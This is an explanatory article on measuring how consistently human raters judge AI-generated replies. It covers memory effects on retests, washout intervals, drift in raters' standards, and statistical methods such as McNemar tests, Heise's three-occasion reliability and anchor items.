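| No opinion | Low | "No opinion" | Vague |
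| Near tie | Low | "Equally good" | Mention the same strengths and weaknesses |
| Opinion formed on the spot | Often high | Still picks a reply | Mention different features |
| Considered change of mind | Often high | Still picks a reply | The second explains what was wrong with the first |

The written reasons are the most informative, because only they distinguish an opinion formed on the spot from a considered change of mind. But they are slow to collect, and giving a reason may change the verdict. An organiser can save time by asking for reasons on only a random sample of items, on both occasions. If raters were asked only after a verdict had changed, they would know that they had contradicted themselves and might invent a change of mind to explain it.

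Raters can misuse "equally good" just as they can misuse the middle score, so an organiser who adds the option should check how often each rater uses it.

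## How memory of the first verdict raises self-agreement

A rater may repeat a verdict only because they remember giving it. Suppose a rater compares two replies to someone who made another person wait out of spite, and prefers the critical one. When the same pair comes back an hour later, the rater may remember that choice and click it again without weighing the replies. The organiser records a match, as if the rater had judged the pair twice. This recall effect makes raters look more stable than they are.

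### What raters carry over

If a rater remembers the first verdict itself and repeats it, the second provides no new evidence about how they judge.

A rater may instead remember their reason, for example that the critical reply got a fact about the quarrel wrong. If they check the reply again, they could find that they had misread it, so the second verdict is partly a new judgement. But they will be checking the same feature as before, so if they form opinions on the spot, the retest won't show how unsettled their opinion is.

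Some raters will recognise the pair but not remember their verdict. They may realise that the organiser is checking their consistency and want to look consistent. If they read more carefully as a result, the second verdict is a real judgement, though not typical of their ordinary work. If they instead try to work out what they must have said before, they are not answering the question on the form, and their verdict is hardly new evidence.

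A text can also be easier to process the second time, even for a rater who doesn't recognise it, an effect psychologists call priming. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, suggest that priming influences raters who see an item twice in one session. These raters judge the item afresh, but their two judgements aren't independent. Priming might even lower self-agreement, if a reply that is easier to follow the second time seems better written and gets a higher score.

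### How much recall adds

Suppose a rater simply recalls a share $m$ of their verdicts and judges the other items afresh, with an expected self-agreement of $a$. The recalled verdicts always match, so the observed self-agreement is

$$a_{obs} = m + (1 - m)a$$

If a rater's real self-agreement $a$ is 0.70 and they remember and repeat 40% of their first verdicts, the organiser will observe self-agreement of 0.82. For two-way choices, the highest accuracy compatible with self-agreement of 0.82 is 90%, but with the real value of 0.70 it is only about 82%.

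Recall adds $m(1-a)$ to self-agreement, so it raises the scores of inconsistent raters most. With $m = 0.40$, a rater who tosses a coin for every verdict rises from 50% to 70%, while a rater with a self-agreement of 90% rises only to 94%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 24. If raters differ in how much they remember, their order can reverse. A rater with a true self-agreement of 70% who recalls 40% of their verdicts will score 82%, ahead of a rater with a true self-agreement of 78% who recalls none.

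An organiser who knew $m$ could remove the effect of memory by calculating $a = (a_{obs} - m)/(1 - m)$. On two-way choices, $a$ can't be below 0.5 under the model of repeated choice, so $m$ can't exceed $2a_{obs} - 1$. This limit isn't much help in practice, because an observed figure of 82% allows any $m$ up to 64%. Someone who tossed a coin for every verdict but remembered 64% of the results would also score 82%.

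In the model, raters remember easy and difficult items equally often. Suppose a rater always gives the same verdict on 40 items out of 100 and chooses at random on the other 60, so $a$ is again 0.70. If the 40 verdicts they remember are all on items they were sure about, observed self-agreement stays at 70%. If all 40 are on items they were unsure about, it rises to 90%. Recall could favor either kind of item, because raters may remember an easy verdict on a reply that annoyed them or a difficult choice that took them five minutes.

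The model also assumes that the memories are accurate. A rater who wrongly remembers choosing the gentle reply may contradict themselves because of it.

### How long researchers wait

In September 2022, Abercrombie and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, for papers that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. They found only 56 among more than 80,000. Many of the others had no human annotation, and the search may have missed papers that used different terms, but reporting self-agreement is clearly rare. More than half of the 56 papers were about machine translation.

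Fifteen of the papers (27%) didn't give enough information to work out the retest interval. In most of the others, annotators repeated items within the same session, when they were most likely to remember them. The longer intervals ranged from a few minutes to a year. Without the interval, a reader can't tell whether 82% self-agreement in one paper is better than 74% in another, since the 82% might come from a single afternoon and the 74% from a retest two weeks later.

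Memory can also affect results when radiologists read an image twice to compare two ways of displaying it. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reviewed 110 experiments from two radiology journals and found 68 in which memory could have affected the results. Sixteen of the 68 (24%) didn't report whether there was a gap between readings, which is hardly better than the reporting in language research. Of the 52 that did, 46 had left a gap, and the median gap was 14 days.

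### Why agreement falls as the interval grows

Li, Ge and colleagues (2010), in *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags*, measured the self-agreement of annotators who linked the characters in Chinese sentences to the matching words in English translations. The F-score, which would be 100% if an annotator drew exactly the same links both times, was 98.2% after one week, 97.1% after two weeks and 94.5% after a month. The shortfall from perfect agreement roughly tripled between one week and one month.

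Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, found a similar decline over much shorter intervals. They asked online workers to score words and short phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive), then gave 180 of the terms to the same workers again a few minutes to a few days later. The workers changed 37% of these scores, by an average of 1.27 points, and did so more often after longer waits.

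Fading memory would produce this pattern, because the observed self-agreement falls towards $a$ as $m$ falls towards zero. A gradual change in the rater's judgement would also produce it. If raters are only forgetting, self-agreement should level off once they have forgotten their first verdicts, whereas it should keep falling if their judgement keeps changing.

The figures from Li and colleagues fall by about one point a week throughout the month, with no sign of levelling off. This fits changing judgement slightly better than fading memory, and an annotator would struggle to remember a long series of individual links. But there are only three figures, the paper doesn't state how many annotators or sentences they come from, and annotators may still have remembered some links after a month.

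For the sentiment scores, fading memory is a more likely explanation than changed opinions, since a person's idea of a positive word probably wouldn't change in two days. However, Kiritchenko and Mohammad don't say they assigned the intervals at random, so the workers who came back days later may have been less consistent to begin with.

To test whether memory raises self-agreement, an organiser could randomly assign items to be rated again in the same session, after two weeks or after four weeks. Self-agreement of 82%, 70% and 70% respectively would suggest that recall had inflated the same-session figure but no longer had an effect at two weeks. If the four-week figure were 65% instead, something other than forgetting would probably have caused the further drop.

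### The same comments in another language

If raters repeat verdicts because they remember an item's wording, translating the item should lower their self-agreement. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran came close to testing this in a study designed for another purpose. They expected raters to be less consistent about hate speech when the language changed, because bilingual people may react less strongly to swearwords in their second language and take different moral positions in it.

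The researchers asked 30 native German speakers fluent in English to label 96 comments from the Fox News website as hateful or not hateful. Half the comments were in English and half were expert translations into German. Two to eight weeks later, the raters labelled all the comments again, with half shown in the same language as before and half in the other. Twenty-eight people completed both rounds, and the analysis covers the 22 who also answered every attention check correctly.

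| How the comments came back | Self-agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| English both times | 71.6% | 0.43 |
| German both times | 72.9% | 0.45 |
| **Same language, combined** | **72.3%** | **0.44** |
| English, then German | 77.2% | 0.54 |
| German, then English | 76.6% | 0.53 |
| **Other language, combined** | **76.9%** | **0.53** |
| **All comments** | **74.5%** | **0.49** |

Raters were slightly more consistent when the language changed. Memory for the wording and different reactions to a second language should both have made them less consistent, so neither effect can have been large unless something else masked it. Raters who waited longer than two weeks weren't noticeably less consistent than those who came back promptly, which also suggests that the prompt raters already remembered little. But this comparison includes only 22 people, who weren't all equally consistent to start with.

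The difference of 4.6 points between the two conditions may be due to chance differences between the comments in each. The paper's regression treats the change of language as a property of the comment, which implies that the same 48 comments changed language for every rater. Those 48 may have been easier to judge. If the comments varied in stability about as much as the texts in *Consistency is Key* did, the difference in self-agreement between two random sets of 48 would have a standard error of about three points. On that rough estimate, exact wording could have raised self-agreement by as much as two points. Under the recall model, this would mean that raters copied fewer than one verdict in ten from memory of the wording.

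The individual raters' results are also inconclusive. Eight of the 22 were more consistent when the language stayed the same. Even if the other 14 were all more consistent when it changed, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. One rater repeated only 20% of their labels, far fewer than random clicking would produce, and lowered the group's average from about 77% to 74.5%.

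Even with a bigger sample of the same kind, the comparison would test memory for a comment's wording but not for its subject. Several comments were about a child's death at Disney World, and a rater could remember such a comment, along with their verdict on it, in either language.

### Waiting periods in medicine

Medical researchers call the gap between two readings a washout period. Many studies of pathologists, who diagnose disease from slides of tissue, leave at least two weeks. The College of American Pathologists recommends this minimum, according to *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists*. *Bringing light to the reading room*, a study of neuroradiologists, left more than six months. The periods vary this much partly because there is little direct evidence about how long readers take to forget their first verdict.

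Haygood, Smith and Sun recommend a gap of seven weeks between readings. They cite *Radiologists remember mountains better than radiographs, or do they?* (Evans, Marom and colleagues, 2015), in which a gap of 50 days eliminated any conscious memory of the images. After gaps of a few minutes to a few days, radiologists in several experiments recognised images only slightly more often than chance. In studies of non-medical pictures, recognition dropped sharply over the first month and more slowly after that, so people might still remember after a year what they remembered after a month.

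*Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* (Fink, Römer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to make remembering easy. Thirty-three radiologists each read ten chest X-rays. After at least a day, and typically a day and a half, each radiologist saw new X-rays of six of the same patients, mixed with X-rays of six other people. They said they remembered 50.0% of the repeated patients, but also 20.2% of the patients they had never seen. If they also falsely claimed to remember 20.2% of the repeated patients they had forgotten, they truly recognised about 37% of the repeated patients.

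Raters can also recognise an item without remembering what they said about it. Fink and colleagues found that radiologists who correctly recognised a patient could give the patient's invented name or place in the original sequence in only 5 of 99 cases. They didn't ask the radiologists to recall their diagnoses, which might have been easier to remember than a name.

Two other experiments tested whether radiologists give more consistent readings of images they recognise. Haygood, Ryan and colleagues, in *Image recognition and consistency of response*, asked radiologists about the position of a catheter and found no significant relationship. If anything, readings of unrecognised images were slightly more consistent. *Consistency of response and image recognition pulmonary nodules* found weak evidence of an effect. Readings of recognised images were slightly more consistent in one of six analyses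 of the data, a borderline result (p = 0.04), and the other five showed no significant relationship.

These results are reassuring for radiology but less so for ratings of advice. Radiologists can look again at the evidence in an X-ray, and where their readings are already very consistent, recall can raise self-agreement only slightly. If a rater's real self-agreement is 95%, copying one verdict in ten from memory would raise the observed figure by only half a point, too little for experiments of this size to detect. The same copying would add three points for a rater whose real self-agreement is 70%.

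### Long replies and short labels

AI outputs may also be more memorable than X-rays or short comments. Chest X-rays look alike, while a page of advice about a particular quarrel contains names, events and perhaps an odd suggestion. Raters may also spend several minutes on the page, and writing down a reason for their verdict would probably help them remember it.

The evidence from shorter texts is mixed. Workers in the sentiment study were more consistent about phrases than about single words, perhaps because phrases are more distinctive or have clearer meanings. In the bilingual study's regression, self-agreement was about five points lower for the longest comments than for the shortest. If memory helped with longer comments after two weeks, the difficulty of judging them outweighed it.

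A rater may remember a prompt well, such as one with a story about spite, but forget which of two similar replies they preferred. The response format also matters, because a choice such as "I chose the critical one" is easier to remember than separate scores out of 100 for accuracy, tone and usefulness.

Recall was probably a bigger problem in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, because after only three days people are likely to remember questions from their own ChatGPT histories. If the participants recalled a fifth of their choices, the observed self-agreement of 68% would imply only 60% on the questions they judged afresh. The study didn't measure how many choices they actually recalled.

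### Reducing recall

Waiting longer between ratings is the most obvious remedy, but it delays the project and loses raters. In *Observer Performance in the Use of Digital and Optical Microscopy*, eight pathologists took about a year to complete four sessions, with an average gap of six weeks. In *Knowledge of cytology results affects the performance of colposcopy*, a study of doctors who examine the cervix for signs of cancer, 71 people signed up and 38 completed both surveys, six weeks apart. Losing raters shrinks the sample and raises self-agreement if the more careful raters are the ones who return. A long wait also gives a rater's standards time to change, which lowers self-agreement for a reason other than forgetting.

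Putting many other items between the two showings adds no work if raters would have to rate those items anyway. The items need to resemble the repeats, because a piece of relationship advice will stand out among a hundred summaries of financial reports. Haygood, Smith and Sun expect conscious memory to play only a minor role, even without a gap, if researchers take other precautions, such as showing the images in a different random order each time. They were writing about medical images, however, and a few dozen long replies may be easier to remember than a few dozen X-rays.

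Swapping the left and right replies between sessions prevents a rater from repeating the first verdict by remembering which side they chose, but they may still remember that they chose the blunt reply. The multicentre pathology study similarly rotated its images to a different angle at each session.

Another common precaution in radiology doesn't work for retests of self-agreement. When researchers compare two kinds of image, they can have half the readers start with one kind and half with the other, so that memory helps both equally and doesn't bias the comparison. A retest measures how often a rater's two verdicts match, and memory of the first verdict raises that figure whatever order the items come in.

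Paraphrasing or translating a reply prevents raters from recognising it by its exact wording, but it also creates a new item, which they may have good reasons to score differently, as with the reactor prompts in *PluriHarms*. The bilingual raters agreed with each other slightly less on German comments than on English ones, and the researchers suspect that translation had added some ambiguity. Before using a reworded reply, an organiser could show the two versions to separate groups of raters and check that the groups give similar verdicts. This would catch a shift in the average, but not opposite shifts by individual raters that cancel out. Changing only the names and places in a story about a quarrel is safer, but a rater would probably still recognise the quarrel.

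An organiser can instead keep the replies unchanged but show them alongside different ones. Kiritchenko and Mohammad recommend best-worst scaling, in which a rater sees four items and picks the best and the worst. Those two picks determine five of the six possible comparisons between the items. If the same two replies appear in two different sets of four, the rater will usually compare them both times but as part of a different choice, so remembering the first answer will help less. The drawback is that the rater has to read four replies each time, which is quick for single words but slow for pages of advice.

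Asking raters whether they recognise an item is easy, but their answers are unreliable. At the error rates that Fink and colleagues observed, about a quarter of the "yes" answers on repeated items would be false memories. The organiser should also ask about some new items, to measure how often each rater claims to recognise something they have never seen. The question should come after all the verdicts, since asking earlier would tell raters that some items are repeats. Discarding the recognised items is risky, because they may be the most distinctive ones or those the rater feels most strongly about.

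Asking raters what they remember choosing would be more informative. An organiser could describe a few of the earlier items without showing the replies again, and ask which reply the rater had preferred. A rater who remembered nothing would be right about half the time by guessing, so if raters were right 70% of the time, they would have remembered about 40% of their choices. That estimate could be used as $m$ in the recall model, as long as the items in the memory test were a random sample and the rater didn't have to judge them again afterwards. It would probably be somewhat too high, because a rater who has forgotten the verdict can still guess it from the kind of reply they usually like.

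## Changes in a rater's standards between occasions

A long wait before a retest reduces recall but gives the rater's standards time to change. A rater who scored a page of advice in March may be stricter by June, or may care about something they used to overlook. Either change lowers self-agreement, even if the rater reads carefully both times.

**Severity drift** is a change in how strictly a rater applies the same criteria. For example, the rater may still look for accuracy and kindness but want more of both before giving a 4. **Criteria drift** is a change in what the rater counts as good or bad, such as when they come to value kindness more or start marking replies down for flattery. Fatigue or routine can also make raters apply the same standards less carefully, so their scores distinguish less well between good and bad replies.

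### How each change affects the figures

If a rater scores every reply one point lower on the second occasion, exact agreement is 0% but the test-retest correlation is still 1. Of the forms of the intraclass correlation, only the absolute-agreement form falls. Real changes in severity are less uniform, because a reply that already has the lowest score can't lose another point. If a rater becomes much stricter, scores cluster at the bottom of the scale and the test-retest correlation falls too.

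Counting scores within one point of each other as matches can hide severity drift. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), a study of how AI-written text frames demographic groups, one annotator's scores on concealed repeats matched exactly 54.2% of the time and were within one point 86.1% of the time. A rater who had become one point stricter on every item would get 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second. Neither measure shows whether the one-point changes were mostly up or mostly down.

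Pairwise choices hide severity drift even more thoroughly. A rater who takes a point off every reply takes it off both replies in a pair, so the same one still wins. Criteria drift does change pairwise choices, but only on some pairs. Take the two replies to the person who made somebody wait out of spite, and suppose that the rater privately gives the critical one 5 for accuracy and 2 for warmth, and the encouraging one 3 for accuracy and 5 for warmth. In March, accuracy counts for 70% of the rater's overall impression:

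$$\text{critical: } 0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 2 = 4.1 \qquad \text{encouraging: } 0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 5 = 3.6$$

By June, accuracy and warmth count equally, so the critical reply scores 3.5 and the encouraging one 4.0. The rater now prefers the encouraging reply, although the average of the two scores has fallen only slightly, from 3.85 to 3.75. The preference reverses when the weight on accuracy drops below 60%. If one reply had been both more accurate and warmer, the rater would have preferred it under any weights.

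Easy pairs, in which one reply is better in every respect, therefore help to tell criteria drift from fatigue. A tired rater makes mistakes even on these pairs. A rater who is fully attentive the first time but guesses on 20% of items the second time will contradict themselves on about 10% of easy pairs.

| Change in the rater | Average score | Exact agreement | Correlation | Self-agreement on pairs |
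|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity drift | Rises or falls | Falls | Stays about the same | Stays the same |
| Criteria drift | May not move | Falls | Falls | Falls where the replies have opposite strengths |
| Fatigue or routine | May not move | Falls | Falls | Falls even on easy pairs |

### Which way the verdicts change

An organiser can look for severity drift in pass/fail verdicts by counting the changes in each direction, which the self-agreement rate does not show. Suppose a rater judges 100 replies twice and changes 20 verdicts, so self-agreement is 80%. If 10 passes became fails and 10 fails became passes, the changes look like noise. If 18 passes became fails and only 2 fails became passes, the rater has probably become stricter.

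The comparison works because a rater whose standards haven't changed is equally likely to switch in either direction. If they pass an item with probability $p$ on each occasion, a pass followed by a fail has probability $p(1-p)$, and so does a fail followed by a pass. This holds for every item, however difficult. An exact McNemar test gives the probability that flips of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as the observed changes. For 18 against 2, that probability is about 1 in 2,500.

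Kappa doesn't reveal the difference. If the rater passed 60 of the 100 replies the first time, kappa is 0.58 for the even split and 0.61 for the uneven one, so the rater who became stricter gets a slightly higher kappa.

The organiser has to choose which replies to repeat without regard to the first verdict. If only failed replies are rated again, every change will be from fail to pass, and the rater will seem to have become more lenient. Recall is less of a problem here than elsewhere, since a verdict repeated from memory adds no change in either direction and only reduces the number of changes to count.

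The test also misses most criteria drift. A rater who comes to prefer warmth will pass some replies they used to fail and fail some they used to pass, which could easily produce a split of 10 and 10. An organiser who suspects this can test groups of replies separately. If the warm replies mostly moved from fail to pass and the blunt ones mostly from pass to fail, noise is an unlikely explanation.

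Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, applied the direction test to labels with no verifiable answer. Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in papers on language processing, without knowing which papers they came from, and marked whether each use annoyed them. They worked in two batches on different days. Each batch repeated 40 of its early items later in disguised form, so each rater had 80 repeats.

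The first rater gave the same label to 61 of the 80 (76%) and the second to 67 (84%). The first rater changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else. The second changed two to "annoying" and none from it. The test did not detect drift in either rater (p = 1 and p = 0.5), but with so few changes it had little chance of detecting any. Even if every change goes in the same direction, p falls below 0.05 only with at least six changes.

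A second check used all the labels, not just the repeats. The items came in random order, so any trend in the share that a rater found annoying would have to come from the rater or from chance. The first rater reported that reading so many examples had made them more discerning, yet the share they found annoying was flat after the first fifth of the work. The second rater found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no trend within either batch. The rise might be chance (p = 0.07 for the trend over the whole order). The hidden repeats couldn't have detected it, because a retest only detects drift between the two showings of an item, and both showings were in the same batch.

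### Learning what to look for by grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. Their tool, EvalGen, helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. A developer lists criteria for a good output and grades some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades.

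Nine people who had built products with language models each tried the tool for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. Most used the supplied task, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo had picked out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and described each name in a sentence. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they kept revising those criteria as they graded, and some went back and changed earlier grades.

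Five of the nine participants changed their criteria. They added criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't anticipated, and they reinterpreted existing ones. For instance, two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entries be proper nouns. This change is hard to classify, because one could equally say they kept the criterion and applied it more leniently.

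One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades. In a retest, this would have made the participant look more reliable. A rater who knows that the organiser values consistency may keep applying a standard they no longer believe in.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants' criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adapting them to the model's outputs, and new outputs would prompt new changes. They compare this to courts revising their standards as new cases arrive. They may be right, but 40-minute sessions can't show what happens after weeks of grading. Participants also invented their own criteria, so they were freer to change them than a hired rater with a page of instructions. And nobody judged the same outputs again without seeing their first grades, so the study doesn't measure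 how often changes in criteria reverse verdicts.

Later work is consistent with the idea that raters' standards change between occasions, but doesn't measure the change much better. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated chatbot answers in three rounds. They tended to merge separate criteria, such as usefulness and comprehensiveness, into a few overall impressions, and their evaluations drifted from round to round. But the third round used a different, more analytical procedure, which could account for some of the change.

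### Evidence from longer projects

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The students were native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, and worked through the tweets in seven batches of about 500. Their agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, and more than half of the drop came between the fourth and fifth batches.

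The tweets don't seem to have become harder. Agreement was almost the same for short and long tweets, and for tweets that were clearly in Setswana and ones that might have been in a related language. The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but most of this happened before agreement fell sharply.

Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that two of the students had started labelling on autopilot, because they gave the same label several times in a row more and more often. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. This is weaker evidence than it looks. If labels follow one another at random and label $k$ makes up a share $q_k$ of them, the average run length is

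$$\frac{1}{1 - \sum_k q_k^2}$$

If a rater uses three labels equally often, the average run of identical labels is 1.5. If they use one label 60% of the time and the others 25% and 15%, the average is 1.8. A student who had started calling more tweets neutral would therefore produce longer runs while still reading every tweet. The longer runs would reflect a shift in where the student drew the line between negative and neutral, the distinction the students disagreed about most.

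The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute, and 0.65 for tweets whose first and last labels were more than a day apart. The researchers think that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. But most of the long gaps were in the later batches, so the comparison partly repeats the finding that later batches were worse. The students may well have been sitting together when they labelled the 901 tweets. The researchers say that the students worked independently and couldn't see each other's labels, but any talk about the tweets would also have produced near-perfect agreement.

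None of the students labelled the same tweet twice, so we can't tell from the study whose standards changed. Agreement would fall if one student drifted and the other two didn't, or if all three drifted in different directions. If all three had become stricter together, agreement might not have fallen.

The expert who labelled three Sumerian myths repeated the whole task, months apart, and kept the segment boundaries far more consistently than the labels. Each label gave a segment one of seven functions in the story, such as "contact", "disruption" or "return". Shvets found that in two of the myths, the readings went through much the same functions but often started them one step earlier or later, 1.8 and 2.5 times as often as chance would predict. The expert seems to have kept a similar idea of the plot but moved the points at which one stage became the next. In the third myth, this didn't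 happen more often than chance would predict, and Shvets designed the test only after noticing the pattern.

The labels and boundaries come from the same readings, so the long gaps can't explain why the labels were so much less stable. The gaps could explain some of the instability in the labels, though. The reader's understanding of "disruption" may have changed over the months, or the passages may have been ambiguous enough to get a different label even the next day. Shvets proposes a retest after a short interval to distinguish between these explanations.

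Exam boards have more experience with drift because they have to mark thousands of essays to the same standard over weeks or years. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found that novices, experienced raters and team leaders scored English essays about equally accurately and changed similarly over time. Individual raters' accuracy still varied significantly from one time to another, so experience didn't keep it steady.

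Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises how the company's scoring changed between rounds of tests. Mathematics scores were fairly steady, and raters became slightly stricter on short answers in English. On essays, they became slightly stricter about some traits and moderately more lenient about others. An overall score alone might have shown little change, because the two essay shifts would partly cancel out.

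The total effect on a student's result was less than one point on scales of several hundred points. A company has an interest in reporting a small effect, but the figure is plausible because a student's result combines many answers. When a developer decides whether to release a reply based on one rater's score, there are no other scores to dilute a change in that rater's standards.

Exam researchers can correct for strict and lenient raters with a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each rater's severity along with the difficulty of the items. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), such models usually assume that a rater's severity doesn't depend on the order in which they rate, although severity may change during an assessment and a rating may depend on what came just before it. If a rater's severity changes, a correction based on their average severity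 would be too small when they were strictest and too large when they were most lenient.

### Whether a changed standard is a mistake

A rater who has read 500 pieces of medical advice knows more about how such advice goes wrong than they did after the first ten. They may have learned, for example, that the most confident replies often leave out the dose. If they now fail a reply they passed earlier, the new verdict is better, and counting the change as unreliability penalises the rater for learning. Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers often revise a marking scheme once they see which errors their students make. When raters are judging by their own taste, a changed verdict may be neither an improvement nor a mistake, because people's tastes change.

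Standards can also change for bad reasons. The participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns did so after seeing what the model produced. The original rule may have been too strict, or they may have got used to a fault. Another risk is that how common a category is can change how readily people apply it, which led Zamaraeva and colleagues to keep some older papers in their second batch. A rater who sees fewer and fewer harmful replies may, without learning anything new about harm, start to call milder ones harmful.

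Even if a rater's standards improve, their old and new verdicts can't be compared. Suppose the rater who changed 18 passes to fails and 2 fails to passes was judging 100 replies from model A. They passed 60 of the replies in March and 44 in June. In June they also judged a newer model, B, for the first time and passed 52% of its replies. A developer who compares the first verdicts on each model, 60% and 52%, will conclude that B is worse, but by the June standard B is better, 52% to 44%.

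If a rater's standards change between judging one model's outputs and another's, the organiser can deal with the effect on the comparison without deciding whether the rater was right to change. The rater can judge both models' outputs in the same period, in mixed order, or judge a sample of the old outputs again. A retest can't settle whether to adopt the new standard. Written reasons from both occasions would help with that decision, because "I now check for the dose" is a better reason for the change than "these all seem fine to me now".

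### Why two occasions aren't enough

When a retest is meant to show how carefully a rater judges, the rater may remember their earlier ratings if the interval is short, and their standards may drift if it is long. According to *Two Path Analytic Models Of Test Retest Reliability*, reliability can look too high after a gap of a day or a few days and too low after a gap of several months.

No single interval is sure to avoid both problems, because a rater may still remember earlier scores after their standards have changed. Two occasions also can't show how large either problem is, because they give only one correlation, which depends on both the reliability of the scores and the stability of the rater's views. If that correlation is 0.70, random error may account for the whole shortfall from 1, with no change in the rater's views. Or the scores on each occasion may have a reliability of 0.875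 and the rater's underlying views a correlation of 0.80 between occasions, since $0.875 \times 0.80 = 0.70$.

A third occasion supplies the missing information, by a method that Heise introduced in sociology in 1969. Let $\rho$ be the reliability of the scores on any one occasion, and let $s_{12}$ be the correlation between the rater's underlying views on the first and second occasions. These views are what the scores would show without random error. Heise's method assumes that

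$$r_{12} = \rho\, s_{12} \qquad r_{23} = \rho\, s_{23} \qquad r_{13} = \rho\, s_{12}\, s_{23}$$

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability:

$$\rho = \frac{r_{12} \times r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

If the correlations are 0.70 between neighbouring occasions and 0.60 between the first and the third, the reliability is $0.49/0.60 = 0.82$. The true stability of the rater's views from the first occasion to the third is $0.60/0.82 = 0.73$. An ordinary retest would have given a reliability of 0.70, because it counts real changes of view as random error. The rater's correlation with true quality can be no higher than the square root of the reliability, so using 0.82 instead of 0.70 raises that limit from 0.84 to 0.90.

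Random error lowers the correlation between two occasions by the same amount however far apart they are, while real changes in a rater's views build up over time. If a rater scored the same items on three occasions and their views stayed the same, all three correlations between occasions would be equal. A lower correlation between the first and third occasions than between consecutive ones indicates drift. Correlations can't detect a rater who becomes stricter by the same amount on every item, though, so an organiser should also compare the rater's average scores on each occasion.

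### When the three-occasion method fails

The method depends on three assumptions. First, the scores must be equally reliable on every occasion, which would not hold if the rater were exhausted on the third. Second, the random errors must be unrelated from one occasion to the next. Third, any change in the rater's views after the second occasion must depend only on their views on that occasion, not on their views on the first. Statisticians call a process that meets this third condition a Markov process.

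Recall violates the second assumption, because a rater who repeats a remembered verdict also repeats its random error. Raters usually remember more from the previous occasion than from earlier ones, so recall raises the correlations between neighbouring occasions most. Suppose it raises both of these from 0.70 to 0.75 and leaves the correlation between the first and third occasions at 0.60. The estimated reliability then rises from 0.82 to 0.94, and the estimated stability falls from 0.73 to 0.64, so the rater looks more precise and more changeable than they are. If recall had raised the neighbouring correlations to 0.78, the estimated reliability would be 1.01, which is impossible.

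A temporary change breaks the third assumption. Suppose a rater is annoyed by long replies in the second month and back to normal by the third. The first and third occasions may then correlate more strongly with each other (say, 0.75) than either does with the second (0.70). The method gives a reliability of 0.65 and a stability of 1.15, which is again impossible. An organiser who sees an impossible value at least knows that something is wrong. Smaller violations give believable but wrong numbers, and *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that even minor ones can bias the result badly.

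According to the same paper, the estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, particularly when views change a lot. In the example with correlations of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60, if the rater scored 100 items three times each, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for the reliability at about 0.66 to 0.97. With 50 items, it is about 0.60 to just over 1. Heise's method is therefore better suited to a group of raters, or to a very large set of items, than to assessing one rater.

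### Anchor items and staggered intervals

Anchor items are a simpler way to watch for drift. The organiser saves a fixed set of outputs and has the rater judge them again every month, mixed in with new work. If the rater's average on the anchors falls from 3.6 to 3.0, the rater has probably become stricter, and the organiser can add 0.6 to the later scores to make them comparable with the earlier ones.

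This correction works only if the rater became stricter by the same amount on everything. The set should include replies with opposite strengths, such as accurate but blunt ones and warm but vague ones, so that criteria drift can be detected. If the average scores of the two groups move in opposite directions, no single correction will make the scores comparable.

Recall is an even bigger problem for anchors than for ordinary repeats. A rater who scores the same 20 replies every month will soon remember them, and may keep giving them the old scores while judging new replies by a new standard. The anchor scores will then stay the same, and the organiser won't see from them that the rater's standard has changed.

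An organiser can check whether a rater has become harsher or more lenient without showing them any reply twice, so memory of earlier replies can't affect the result. From 400 replies collected in January, the rater could judge a random 100 in January, a different random 100 in April, and so on. Any difference between the average scores then comes from the rater or from chance differences between the samples. If the rater hadn't changed and the scores had a typical standard deviation of 1.2, the averages of two groups of 100 would differ by more than a third of a point only about one time in twenty. This method can reveal drift in severity, but measuring a rater's self-agreement requires repeated items.

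Staggered retest intervals, which can reveal recall, can also be used to estimate how often a rater would agree with themselves without memory or drift, if each item comes back only once. Suppose the rater has forgotten their first verdicts by four weeks, and self-agreement is 72% then, 70% after eight weeks and 68% after twelve. Extending that line back to a gap of zero gives an estimate of 74%.

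| Method | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Heise's three occasions | Reliability apart from changes of view | Recall and temporary changes distort it, and it misses uniform changes in strictness |
| Fixed anchors | Changes in strictness from month to month | Raters come to remember the anchors |
| Unseen items from an old batch | Changes in strictness, without recall | No figure for self-agreement |
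| Staggered intervals | Self-agreement without recall or drift | Needs many repeats, and the decline may not follow a straight line |

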